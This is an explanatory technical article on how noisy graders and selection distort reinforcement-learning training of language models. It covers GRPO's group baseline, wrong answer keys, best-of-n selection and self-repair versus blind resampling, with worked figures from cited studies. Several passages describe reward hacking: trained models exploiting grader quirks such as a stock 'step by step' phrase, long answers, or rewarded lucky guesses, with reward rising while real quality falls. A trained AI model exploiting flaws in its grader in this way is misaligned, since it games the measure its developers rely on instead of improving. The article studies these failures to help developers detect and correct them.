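One output per prompt was enough for the model to learn. SPO beat GRPO by 3.4 points when the answer was chosen by a vote among sampled outputs, but by only 0.3 points on single answers. On one competition, AIME 24, GRPO was more accurate on single answers, at 77.6 per cent against SPO's 74.9 per cent. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of outputs per prompt, because SPO chooses prompts differently and scales its advantages over the whole batch.

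The baseline reduced the variance of the learning signal by nearly 50 per cent, and when Xu and Ding removed it, accuracy dropped sharply. When they kept the baseline but omitted the eight initial outputs, training was unstable at first and the model never fully caught up with the one that had them. They also tested A*-PO, an earlier method that trains on one output per prompt but calculates its baseline only once. It did worse than SPO, though it also uses a different kind of update.

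SPO does make average training reward harder to interpret, because it chooses prompts more often when their estimated success rate is near 0.5. As the model improves, SPO shifts to prompts the model still often fails, so the average reward can stay flat while the model gets better.

### When the grader makes random mistakes

An inconsistent rater increases regression to the mean but does not necessarily push training in the wrong direction. Suppose a rater gives an essay 7 on average, but sometimes 6 or 8. The expected update depends only on the average reward for each output, so if the rater's errors average zero for every output, they make the update more variable without changing its expected value.

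A grader that gives only 0 or 1 can't make errors of this kind, since it can only underrate a right answer and only overrate a wrong one. Let a now stand for the false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts, and c for the false-negative rate, the share of right outputs that it rejects. A wrong output then has an average reward of a and a right one an average of 1 − c, so

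E[observed reward | true reward r] = a + (1 − a − c)r

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The constant a drops out of the expected update, as a baseline does, so the errors multiply the expected update by (1 − a − c). If the grader accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20 per cent of right ones (c = 0.2), the factor is 0.7. In the two-answer model at p = 0.5, the average gain per update then falls from 0.0125 to about 0.009, and 15 per cent of updates go the wrong way. The same formula fits the sound and poor methods, with luck in place of grader error. Both rates are 0.2 there, so the factor is 0.6 and the average change in θ is 0.03 instead of 0.05.

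The sign of the factor determines whether the model learns. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive three cases for GRPO. If the factor is positive, accuracy rises. If it is zero, the grader gives no information, and accuracy changes only by chance. If it is negative, the grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and accuracy falls. They tested these predictions by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, on Python tasks with artificial grader errors. Its accuracy on separate tasks rose when the factor was positive and fell when it was negative.

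According to Rad and colleagues, grading errors in the positive case only slow training, and a factor of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. Their formulas imply a greater slowdown for a model that is already close to perfect. If the grader has error rates of 10 and 20 per cent, a model that starts with half its answers wrong needs about three times as many steps to reduce its errors to 1 per cent as it would with a perfect grader, and about nine times as many to reach 0.1 per cent. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. With a perfect grader, this standard deviation shrinks as the model's errors become rare, which enlarges the updates. If the grader keeps rejecting right answers, the standard deviation stays large and the updates stay small.

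### When the mistakes depend on the output

The formula assumes that the grader's errors depend only on whether an output is right. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model graders accepted 35 to 66.8 per cent of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. If the graders accept fewer wrong answers without the phrase, the update makes the phrase more likely whether or not the answer is right. The errors are then correlated with the gradient of log π, which adds a term to the expected update that averaging does not remove.

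Cai and colleagues found such harm when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averaged 12.6 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks before training. Training raised the average to 15.9 per cent when a rule-based program checked the answers, but lowered it to 8.7 per cent when a language model judged them.

In another experiment, Cai and colleagues made the grader's errors depend on an answer's format. The grader accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers. It rejected 5 per cent of right answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent. The constant-rate formula would predict slower learning rather than a decline, because a right answer in any format was still more likely to earn a reward than a wrong one.

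With Cai and colleagues' two corrections, the model reached 31.2 and 31.9 per cent on the same noisy rewards. The more successful correction subtracts a constant from every reward. This constant is a baseline, so subtracting it can't change the expected update in REINFORCE. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the extra steps in GRPO, such as clipping. Their corrected runs also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation within each group. The loss in the uncorrected run therefore probably came largely from how GRPO processed the rewards, and not only from a bias in the rewards themselves.

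Errors that a grader repeats every time cause no regression to the mean, but they can do more damage in training than random errors. Suppose the answer key for a prompt is wrong. The grader then rejects every right answer, so c is 1, and accepts the share a of wrong answers that match the key. The factor 1 − a − c becomes −a, and training on that prompt makes the model worse. The damage is greatest when the model already gives the key's wrong answer often.

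Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answer keys made up of wrong answers it had itself produced. Earlier work had reported that models learn almost as well from such keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked the data behind one of those reports and removed 16.4 per cent of it, mostly answers marked wrong that were right. After training on the remaining wrong keys, the model's accuracy was 8.5 to 10 per cent lower than after training on correct ones, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

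The average reward during training was 149 per cent higher with the wrong answer keys than with the correct ones, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers. A rising average reward on random prompts therefore shows that the model agrees with the grader more often, which is evidence of better answers only if the grader is right.

Ordinary human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang found errors in 62 per cent of 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original tasks were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate than the same models trained on corrected versions. The correction that worked best for Cai and colleagues did not consistently help.

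Researchers disagree about how many wrong keys it takes to harm training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct keys with each model's most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, accuracy stayed close to that of clean training with up to 30 per cent of the keys wrong. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70 per cent wrong, while Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50 per cent. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of error is safe, but they measured a loss of only 1.5 per cent with 10 per cent of the keys wrong. Their results differ less than their conclusions do, since a loss that small could also count as close to clean training.

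## When chance decides which outputs are trained on

The updates described so far used every output, so lucky and unlucky rewards could cancel out. Many training methods use only some of the outputs they sample. GRPO gets no learning signal from a prompt when all its answers earn the same reward, and other methods train only on the answer with the highest score. Both rules select on a noisy score, so the scores of the remaining outputs are no longer right on average. Whether this misdirects training depends on which of the two rules is used.

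### How GRPO assigns credit

GRPO samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt (G is often 8 or 16) and uses their average reward r̄ as the baseline, so output i has an advantage of rᵢ − r̄. If two of eight outputs succeed, r̄ is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The original algorithm then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.433, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. Some variants skip the division, which simplifies the mathematics.

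If all the outputs in a group succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. For a prompt with success rate p and G sampled outputs, the chance of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight outputs, the chance is 43 per cent when the success rate is 0.1, but less than 1 per cent when it is 0.5.

When success rates vary across prompts, more groups are empty than the average rate suggests. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves this in general. The two distributions from the discussion of reliability, which both average 0.5, show how large the difference can be. With eight outputs per prompt, 22 per cent of groups are empty if success rates are evenly spread, and 64 per cent if they follow the polarised Beta(0.2, 0.2). In one logged training run with four outputs per prompt, 69 per cent of 800 groups were empty.

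An empty group can still change the model slightly. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that GRPO often includes a second term, independent of the rewards, that pulls the model back towards an earlier version of itself.

### The claim that the advantage is biased

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, looked only at the groups that produce an update, which contain at least one success and one failure. In these mixed groups the average baseline is

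E[r̄ | mixed group] = (p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, the expected average of a mixed group is 0.1/0.57, or about 0.176. The baseline is too high in every such group, because the average is at least 1/8, which is more than 0.1.

Yang and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers every success rate p. In mixed groups, the baseline is too high on average when p is below 0.5, correct when p is 0.5, and too low when p is above 0.5. The average error is at most 1/G. A corollary shows that, on average, a right answer to a hard prompt gets too little credit and a wrong answer to an easy prompt gets too small a penalty. They conclude that the model learns too little from hard prompts and exploits easy ones too much.

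### The update over all groups

Yang and colleagues state that the baseline is unbiased if the average includes the empty groups. That average is the relevant one for training, because the model's parameters depend on the sum of all the updates, and an empty group adds zero to that sum.

It follows from a short piece of algebra. Output i contributes 1/G of its own baseline, and separating that part gives

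rᵢ − r̄ = (1 − 1/G) × (rᵢ − average reward of the other G − 1 outputs)

The other outputs are independent of output i, so their average reward is a valid baseline and drops out of the expected update. This leaves (1 − 1/G) times the true gradient, or 7/8 of it for groups of eight. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) derives the same factor for models that answer over several turns. The factor is the same for every prompt with the same group size, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, compares GRPO to being "graded on a curve that includes your own score" and predicts only a modest benefit from leaving that score out.

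For the prompt with p = 0.1, the average credit per answer is as follows.

| | Exact baseline of 0.1 | Group average, mixed groups only | Group average, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

Both values in the last column are 7/8 of the exact ones. The credit for a right answer is the same in the last two columns because GRPO drops a group containing a right answer only if all its answers are right, which almost never happens on such a hard prompt. The credit therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.79 almost entirely because the output is included in its own baseline, rather than because of selection. Credit falls by nearly the same proportion on an easier prompt with p = 0.5, where a right answer gets 0.44 instead of 0.5.

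Selection makes the penalty for wrong answers too large in mixed groups. Groups in which all eight answers fail carry no penalty, which brings the average back down.

Looking only at mixed groups can overstate how much the model learns from hard prompts. Empty groups contribute nothing, so the average update in a mixed group must be the true gradient times (1 − 1/G), divided by the share of groups that are mixed. With G = 8, that is 0.875/0.57, or 1.54 times the true gradient, for p = 0.1, and 0.88 times for p = 0.5. When a hard prompt does produce an update, the update is too large on average, which makes up for the times when it produces none.

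### Drawing again from prompts with one right answer

Yang and colleagues also checked their claim on real prompts. They drew eight answers per prompt from Qwen3-4B-Base and picked 50 prompts each from the mathematics datasets MATH and DAPO-Math-17k for which exactly one of the eight answers was right. They then measured each prompt's success rate with 128 answers. Fewer than 16 of the 128 were right on 24 of the MATH prompts and 15 of the DAPO-Math-17k prompts. The true success rate on these prompts was probably below 1/8, so the baseline of 1/8 had been too high, as they expected.

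On the remaining 26 and 35 prompts, however, at least 16 answers were correct, so the baseline was about right or too low. This is regression to the mean, since some of the prompts had scored low by chance. Prompts with one success in eight have an average success rate of 0.2 if success rates are evenly spread and 0.14 if they follow the polarised distribution, both above 1/8.

The theorem and this result are compatible because they average over different things. For a fixed prompt with p = 0.1, the baseline in mixed groups is too high, but the prompts that produce a baseline of 1/8 have an average success rate above 1/8. A training program has only the baseline, which doesn't distinguish a hard prompt from a moderately difficult one with unlucky samples. How far to adjust such an estimate towards the average of all prompts depends on sample size, which a later section covers.

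### Standard deviations and replaced groups

Changing how GRPO assigns credit affects the expected update in a simple way when rewards are 0 or 1. Suppose the credit for an output depends only on whether it succeeded and on how many others in its group did. For a given prompt, let w₁ be the average credit for a success and w₀ the average credit for a failure, counting empty groups as zero. An output with reward r then has an average credit of

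w₀ + (w₁ − w₀)r

This has the same form as the average reward from a grader with constant error rates, so the expected update is again the true gradient multiplied by a factor, here w₁ − w₀. As long as this factor is positive, the update for each prompt points in the direction of the true gradient on average, and the rule can change only how much weight the prompt gets compared with others. Clipping and GRPO's usual division by the length of each answer complicate this somewhat.

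Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weights, so that a prompt with p = 0.1 counts 1.25 times as much as one with p = 0.5. Yang and colleagues prove that the division does not remove the error they found, because it uses the standard deviation of the same small group. With the exact standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), the harder prompt would count 1.67 times as much. The gap between the actual and exact weights is widest for very hard prompts, as the table below shows.

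If a program replaces empty groups, the relative weight of each prompt depends on how it draws the replacements. If it draws a new prompt at random each time until the batch contains only mixed groups, a prompt with p = 0.1 stays in the batch 57 per cent of the time, and when it stays, its average update is 0.875/0.57 times the true gradient. The 0.57 cancels, so all prompts keep the same relative weight. But if the program keeps drawing new groups for the *same* prompt until one is mixed, every prompt stays in the batch and there is no such cancellation, so a prompt with p = 0.01 gets about 13 times the weight of one with p = 0.5.

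| Rule, with groups of eight | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group average | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The same, with new groups for the same prompt until one is mixed | 11.3 | 1.54 | 0.88 |
| Subtract the group average and divide by the group's standard deviation | 2.61 | 2.33 | 1.86 |
| Divide the exact advantage by the exact standard deviation | 10.1 | 3.33 | 2.00 |

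Each number is the factor by which the rule multiplies the true gradient. Only the ratios within a row affect the balance between prompts. The factors for p = 0.9 are the same as for p = 0.1.

Another option is to keep the empty groups and give their outputs an artificial advantage, as *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) does. The update then differs from GRPO's only in what those groups contribute, so the bias it can add depends on how many of them there are.

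Two rules whose updates point the same way on average can produce very different results. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* compared subtracting the group average with a rule called Sign, which measures outputs against a fixed reference, so that a group of failures still produces an update. By the argument above, both rules follow the true gradient on average. With four outputs per prompt, the model scored 28.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the group average, and 73.8 per cent using Sign. With eight outputs, the scores were 81.7 and 85.8 per cent. Empty groups can evidently do a lot of damage when groups are small. Since the average update still points the right way, the damage comes from wasted outputs and more erratic updates.

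### What HA-DW changes

Yang and colleagues propose a correction, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate C of the model's success rate over recent batches and compares each group's average with it. It then multiplies the credit for each output:

success: λ exp(C − r̄)

failure: λ exp(r̄ − C)

Here λ is a constant, and 1.3 worked best in the paper's tests. With λ at 1.3, if C is 0.5 and one output in eight succeeds, HA-DW multiplies the credit for that success by 1.89 and the penalty for each failure by 0.89. On a prompt that looks easy, it enlarges the penalty for the rare failures and reduces the credit for each success.

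HA-DW raised average accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms (GRPO and its variants GSPO and DAPO), by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points on five mathematics benchmarks and by 1.6 to 3.4 points on two programming benchmarks. For GRPO with Qwen3-4B-Base, the mathematics average rose from 46.5 to 48.7 per cent. Five repeated runs of that comparison showed a gain on each mathematics benchmark, all with p-values below 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation for those gains.

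HA-DW also changes how much each prompt counts, so its gains do not show that GRPO's average update was wrong. With C at 0.5 and credit divided by the standard deviation, HA-DW raises the weight of a prompt with p = 0.1 from 1.25 to 1.62 times that of a prompt with p = 0.5. This is a correction if the aim is to divide credit by the exact standard deviation, which would give 1.67. If the aim is to raise the average success rate, all prompts should have the same factor, and HA-DW moves the weights further from that. There may still be practical reasons to weight hard prompts more.

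Several of Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that reweighting contributes to the gain. A larger group reduces the error they describe. For p = 0.1, going from 8 to 16 outputs lowers the average baseline in mixed groups from 0.176 to 0.123, which removes 70 per cent of the error. If the error had been limiting accuracy, this should have helped a lot, but accuracy rose only from 46.5 to 47.0 per cent. With HA-DW and 8 outputs, it was 48.7 per cent. When they applied HA-DW only to hard prompts, accuracy was 48.2 per cent, so most of the gain came from those prompts. On the MATH500 benchmark, training with HA-DW improved results on the hardest problems by 3.4 per cent and made little difference on the rest.

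The results for λ are harder to explain. Accuracy was 46.5 per cent with λ = 0.5, no better than plain GRPO, and 47.4 per cent with λ = 1. λ should have little effect, because it multiplies all credit equally and the optimiser, AdamW, adjusts for the overall size of the gradients. Either another setting, such as the limit on gradient size, interacts with λ, or results vary more between runs than they did across the five repeated runs.

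HA-DW helps less when the grader is unreliable, because it gives extra weight to rare successes, including outputs wrongly graded as successes. When Yang and colleagues reversed the rewards on some hard prompts during training, HA-DW's lead over GRPO shrank from 2.2 points to 0.6.

The clearest test would be to keep GRPO's credit within each group and multiply all of it by the factor that HA-DW implies for that prompt. If accuracy rose as much as it does with HA-DW, reweighting the prompts would explain the gain. The HA-DW ablations do not include this comparison.

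### Graded rewards

When rewards are on a scale instead of 0 or 1, one grading mistake can distort the credit of a whole group. Suppose four of eight outputs deserve a score of 1 and four deserve 0. Subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives the good outputs an advantage of 1 and the bad ones −1. If the grader gives one of the bad outputs 20 by mistake, the average rises to 3. The good outputs then get −0.31, the other bad ones −0.47, and the misgraded one 2.64. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) warns of this problem with reward models, whose scores can be extreme. Even errors that average zero for every output may not cancel out after the division, because one extreme score shrinks the credit of every other output in its group.

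Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, raise two other objections to using the group average as a baseline. First, it falls below the true average in about half of all groups, and every output in such a group gets too much credit. They acknowledge that the errors cancel over all groups, but argue that too much credit does more harm than too little. Second, a failed answer can earn positive credit if the others in its group are even worse. This would happen even with an exact baseline, because if most answers to a prompt deserve −2 and a few deserve −1, the true average is close to −2 and the answers that deserve −1 are above it. CoRPO prevents this by never letting the baseline drop below the score of an acceptable answer. This deliberately biases the estimate, and Garg and colleagues report that models trained this way did better on tasks unlike those in training.

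The 1 − 1/G result also assumes that an output's reward does not depend on the other outputs. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that GRPO can miss the true gradient when this assumption fails. For example, if a judge ranks the outputs and hands out a fixed total of points, no change to the model can raise the average reward, so the true gradient is zero. GRPO still makes the winning kind of output more likely. The developer may want that, but can't use the average reward to check whether the training worked.

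### Credit for lucky guesses

A right answer can also be lucky because the model guessed it. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, argue that GRPO gives some of its largest rewards to such guesses. With division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a right answer is

√(number of wrong answers / number of right answers)

In a group of 16 with one right answer, that answer's credit is √15, or 3.87, compared with 1 for each right answer when half are right. If the question has four options, random guessing would produce four right answers on average. A group with only one has done worse than guessing, so there is little reason to think the model reasoned its way to that answer, yet the answer gets the largest credit possible.

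Wang and colleagues describe three cases in which this matters:

- **Questions with few possible answers.** If the model reasons correctly 10 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of four options at random, 32.5 per cent of its answers are right, and more than two thirds of those are guesses.
- **Apparently open questions with a small range of likely answers.** They sorted the problems in MATH-7.5K, a common training set, by the form of the answer, and classed 56 per cent as bounded, for example because the answer is a whole number between −10 and 10.
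- **Search agents.** The reward depends only on the final answer, so an agent that made pointless searches on the way gets the same credit as one that searched well.

The second case is weaker than it looks from the 56 per cent figure. According to Wang and colleagues' figures, a random guess succeeds 4.76 per cent of the time on the small whole numbers and 1 per cent or less on nearly all the other bounded problems. The average over the whole set is about 1.5 per cent, or roughly one lucky guess in every four groups of 16. A model with some idea of the answer would guess correctly more often.

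Rewarding lucky guesses does not necessarily train the model to guess. In the four-option example the success rate is 0.325, so with an exact baseline an answer from reasoning has an advantage of 0.675. Guesses have an average advantage of 0.25 − 0.325 = −0.075, because the penalties for unlucky guesses outweigh the rewards for lucky ones. Over many groups the update therefore favours reasoning, as it favoured the sound method over the poor one earlier.

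A more lasting problem arises when the model cannot solve a multiple-choice question at all. If the right option is C, every output that guesses C is rewarded, so training makes the model memorise C as the answer to that question, which doesn't help it with other questions. Sampling more outputs doesn't fix this, because guessing C is rewarded every time.

Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, which gives every right answer the same credit, regardless of the other answers in its group, and scales the penalties so that the group's total is zero. They trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and averaged its accuracy over four benchmarks with open-ended answers and four with a limited choice of answers.

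| Training method | Open answers (%) | Limited choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.0 | 38.5 |
| DAPO | 29.7 | 42.8 |
| SignBalance | 30.1 | 43.1 |

SignBalance outperformed GRPO almost only on benchmarks where guessing is easy, as Wang and colleagues predicted. But DAPO did nearly as well on those benchmarks, even though it computes advantages the same way as GRPO and differs mainly in clipping and sampling. SignBalance's gain may therefore have a cause other than removing the credit for lucky guesses.

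SignBalance also changes how much weight each prompt gets. In groups of 16, it gives a prompt with a success rate of 0.9 about seven times the weight of one with 0.1, whereas GRPO gives them the same weight. HA-DW instead increased the weight of hard prompts relative to average ones, yet both methods beat GRPO. The two experiments used different models and benchmarks, but together their results are a reason not to treat a higher benchmark score as proof that a method has corrected an error in GRPO.

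### Training on the best of n outputs

Some training programs draw n outputs for a prompt, keep the one with the highest score and train the model to imitate it. This selects much more strongly than GRPO does, and the chosen output's score is always suspect.

Suppose an output's score is its quality plus random noise, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the highest-scoring of 16 outputs has an average score of 1.77 × √2, or 2.50. Half the variance in scores comes from quality, so the reliability is 0.5 and, by the prediction equation, that output's average quality is 1.25. The other 1.25 is noise, which would average zero if the grader scored the same output again.

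| Outputs drawn | Average score of the best | Its average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

Drawing more outputs still improves the quality of the one the program keeps, so training on it is worthwhile. But the scores overstate the improvement by a factor of two, and the absolute gap between score and quality widens as n grows. Even if the trained model imitates its training examples perfectly, its average score will be lower than theirs.

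Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same effect in business decisions. An analyst who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, and all of it is error. The disappointment is smaller when the true values lie further apart, which Smith and Winkler confirmed in 2007 after correcting an error in their simulations. They recommend Bayesian methods that lower high estimates in advance.

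*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies this to programs that propose changes to an AI system and keep the one that scores best. With K candidates, it gives the average overstatement as

(1 − ρ) σ κ + E[c]

where ρ is the reliability, σ the standard deviation of the measured scores and κ the average maximum of K standard normal draws. With the numbers above, the first term is 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.77 = 1.25. The second term, E[c], is zero if the candidates are scored on fresh tasks.

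Keeping a change only if it seems to help makes the problem worse. Suppose a change lowers performance by 1 point and the measurement has a standard deviation of 1 point. The change will seem to help about 16 per cent of the time, and when it does, the measured gain will average about 0.53 points, which is 1.53 points above the true effect. Keeping the change then makes the system worse while its recorded score improves. The same applies when a developer picks the best of several saved versions of a model.

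In AI alignment, the loss of quality relative to the score is called regressional Goodhart. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which Lambert gives in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A perfect grader avoids the problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for choosing the best of n outputs.

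Real graders also make systematic errors, which survive in the trained model. Suppose the score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts, each with mean 0 and variance 1: quality, a preference for long answers, and random noise. The best of 16 outputs then scores 3.06 on average, with 1.02 from each part. A model that imitates such outputs keeps the gains from quality and length but not from noise, so its new outputs score 2.04 higher on average than before, and half of that gain comes from length. Scoring fresh outputs with the same grader would remove the effect of luck but not the preference for length.

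Rare but large grading errors can make stronger selection harmful. Suppose that, in the example with only quality and noise, the grader also adds 10 points by mistake to one output in 100, regardless of quality. With 16 outputs, there is a 15 per cent chance that at least one gets the bonus, and the chosen output has an average quality of about 1.07. With 256 outputs, the chance rises to 92 per cent and the average quality falls to about 0.6, although the winning scores are far higher.

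Lambert describes the corresponding pattern in training with reward models, where the reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers levels off and then declines. In 2022, Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model with one reward model and used the other to check its progress. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the first reward model no longer meant higher scores from the second. This check can expose errors peculiar to the first reward model, but not errors that both share. For example, if the people who supplied the preferences liked long answers, both reward models will have learned to score long answers higher.

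## Retrying after criticism compared with drawing again

A developer can also give a model feedback without training it, by adding the failed answer, an error message or a criticism to the prompt and asking the model to try again. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the developer can sample the same model again without the feedback and measure how often it succeeds anyway.

### What the second attempt would have achieved anyway

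Suppose a model fails 100 tasks on which its average success rate is 0.3. The developer shows it the error message for each one, and 35 of the second attempts succeed. Blind resampling, which means drawing again with no feedback, would have solved about 30 of the tasks, so the feedback accounts for only about 5 percentage points of the apparent rise from 0 to 35 per cent.

The number of attempts matters too, because systems that use feedback often let the model retry several times. If a model has success rate p on a task, the chance that at least one of k independent outputs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.2, this is 20 per cent for one output and 67 per cent for five. A developer who compares five rounds of feedback with a single answer may credit the feedback with 47 percentage points that come from the extra draws. A fair comparison gives blind resampling the same number of outputs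 and a grader, such as a test suite, that can pick out a successful one.

Even among tasks that the model has failed eight times, it solves 31 per cent within four more draws if success rates across all tasks are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and 8 per cent if they follow the polarised distribution Beta(0.2, 0.2).

### Repair with an equal number of programs

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for programming. They had a model write several programs and checked them with a test suite. If none passed, the model received each failed program with its error message, explained the fault in words and wrote a new version. They compared the number of tasks solved this way with the number solved by drawing the same total number of programs independently.

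Whether repair beat independent draws depended on how Olausson and colleagues divided the samples between first attempts and repairs. For each of 300 tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems, GPT-4 wrote ten programs and then tried to repair each one once, for up to 20 programs in all. It solved 5% more tasks this way than with 20 independent draws. When it wrote only two programs and tried to repair each one ten times, it solved 3% fewer tasks than with 22 independent draws. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger first batch is more likely to contain a program close enough to a correct one to repair.

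The largest gain for GPT-4 on APPS was 8 per cent. On HumanEval, which has easier problems, the largest gains were 10 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama and 3 per cent for GPT-3.5. Each figure comes from the best of many ways to divide the budget, so luck may have inflated it slightly.

These ratios cover all the tasks, including those the first batch already solved, so they understate the difference on the failed ones. Suppose ten draws solve 50 per cent of tasks and resampling with ten more brings the total to 54. A ratio of 1.05 means that repair reaches 56.7 per cent instead, so it adds 6.7 points where resampling adds 4. That is a large difference for anyone who cares mainly about the hard tasks.

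Olausson and colleagues also found that when a stronger model wrote the explanations used as feedback, for example GPT-4 for GPT-3.5, the weaker model solved more tasks than it did with independent draws at every budget they tested. The explanations gave the weaker model information it could not reliably produce itself. However, the budget counted only programs, so it left out the higher price of the stronger model, which could have written the programs itself.

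Programmers explained GPT-4's coding errors better than GPT-4 did. Sixteen programmers wrote explanations for 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong, two per program, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each. Of these repairs, 52.6 per cent passed, compared with 33.3 per cent when GPT-4 used its own explanations. Both groups of repairs started from the same failed programs, so regression to the mean affects them equally and cannot explain the difference of 19.3 points. It could still account for part of the 33.3 per cent, since the experiment did not include new programs generated without feedback. GPT-4's explanations were clearly wrong in 32 of 80 cases and the programmers' in 7 of 80.

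The GPT-4 version in these experiments dates from March 2023, and later models may diagnose their own code better.

### Which part of the feedback helps

Feedback on a program usually combines the failed code, the test results and an instruction to try again. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) separated these parts, using three small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and two sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. İşcan selected 290 task-model pairs, here called units, in which all eight earlier programs had failed the public tests.

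Each unit got four new programs under each of five conditions, at a temperature of 0.8. A unit counted as solved if at least one of the four passed both the public tests and a second set of tests that never appeared in the prompt.

| Added to the task | Units solved | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 | 9.0% |
| Failed code and test facts | 26 | 9.0% |
| Test facts only | 15 | 5.2% |
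| Failed code and placebo | 11 | 3.8% |
| Failed code only | 8 | 2.8% |

The test facts were up to six public tests that the earlier program had failed. The placebo replaced them with the same number of bullet points of generic advice, which contained nothing about the task. All three prompts that included code also told the model that its solution had failed and asked for a corrected, different one.

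Code plus facts and blind resampling each solved 26 units on which the model had failed eight times. Without the blind condition, code plus facts would have looked like a success. On the public tests alone, blind resampling did slightly better, with 42 units against 35 for code plus facts. Those 42 are 14.5 per cent of the sample, between the 8 and 31 per cent expected from the two distributions above.

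İşcan compared the conditions unit by unit. If two conditions work equally well and only one solves a unit, it is equally likely to be either one. The p-values below are corrected for three comparisons.

| Comparison | Solved only by the first | Solved only by the second | Net | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling and failed code | 25 | 7 | +18 | 0.0021 |
| Code plus facts and failed code | 21 | 3 | +18 | 0.0004 |
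| Code plus facts and code plus placebo | 22 | 7 | +15 | 0.0041 |

Showing a model its failed code was therefore worse than showing it nothing. Adding the test facts offset the loss. The placebo, generic advice in the same layout, helped much less, which suggests that the content of the test facts mattered.

İşcan had first noticed the two differences of 18 in an earlier run, where he had not planned to test them, so luck could have inflated them. He then registered them as hypotheses and generated a new set of programs, and both differences were 18 again. Luck in the first set of programs is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the repeat used the same 290 units, so it provides little evidence about other tasks.

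On 60 units from outside the main sample, the differences were much smaller. Blind resampling and code plus facts each beat the failed code by one unit, and the placebo beat the real facts by two. Too few units were solved for these results to overturn the main ones, but they leave the benefit of the test facts uncertain.

A sixth condition tested whether the instruction to write a different solution had caused the harm. Given the instruction without the failed code, the models solved 23 units, 3 fewer than with blind resampling (p = 0.36) and 15 more than when the prompt included the failed code (p = 0.0026). The harm therefore appeared mainly when the failed code was included. Prompt length could still explain it, because prompts with failed code averaged about 1,290 characters and blind ones about 406.

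### How to read the tie

Code plus facts and blind resampling each solved 26 units, or 9 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to +4.4 percentage points. Feedback could therefore solve about 50 per cent more units than blind resampling, or about 50 per cent fewer, so the equal totals do not establish that the two methods work equally well.

The two conditions solved mostly different units, with only six in common. Chance produces a similar pattern, so the small overlap doesn't show that feedback helps with different tasks. Under the polarised distribution, two separate runs of blind resampling would each solve about 23 of the 290 units and have about eight in common.

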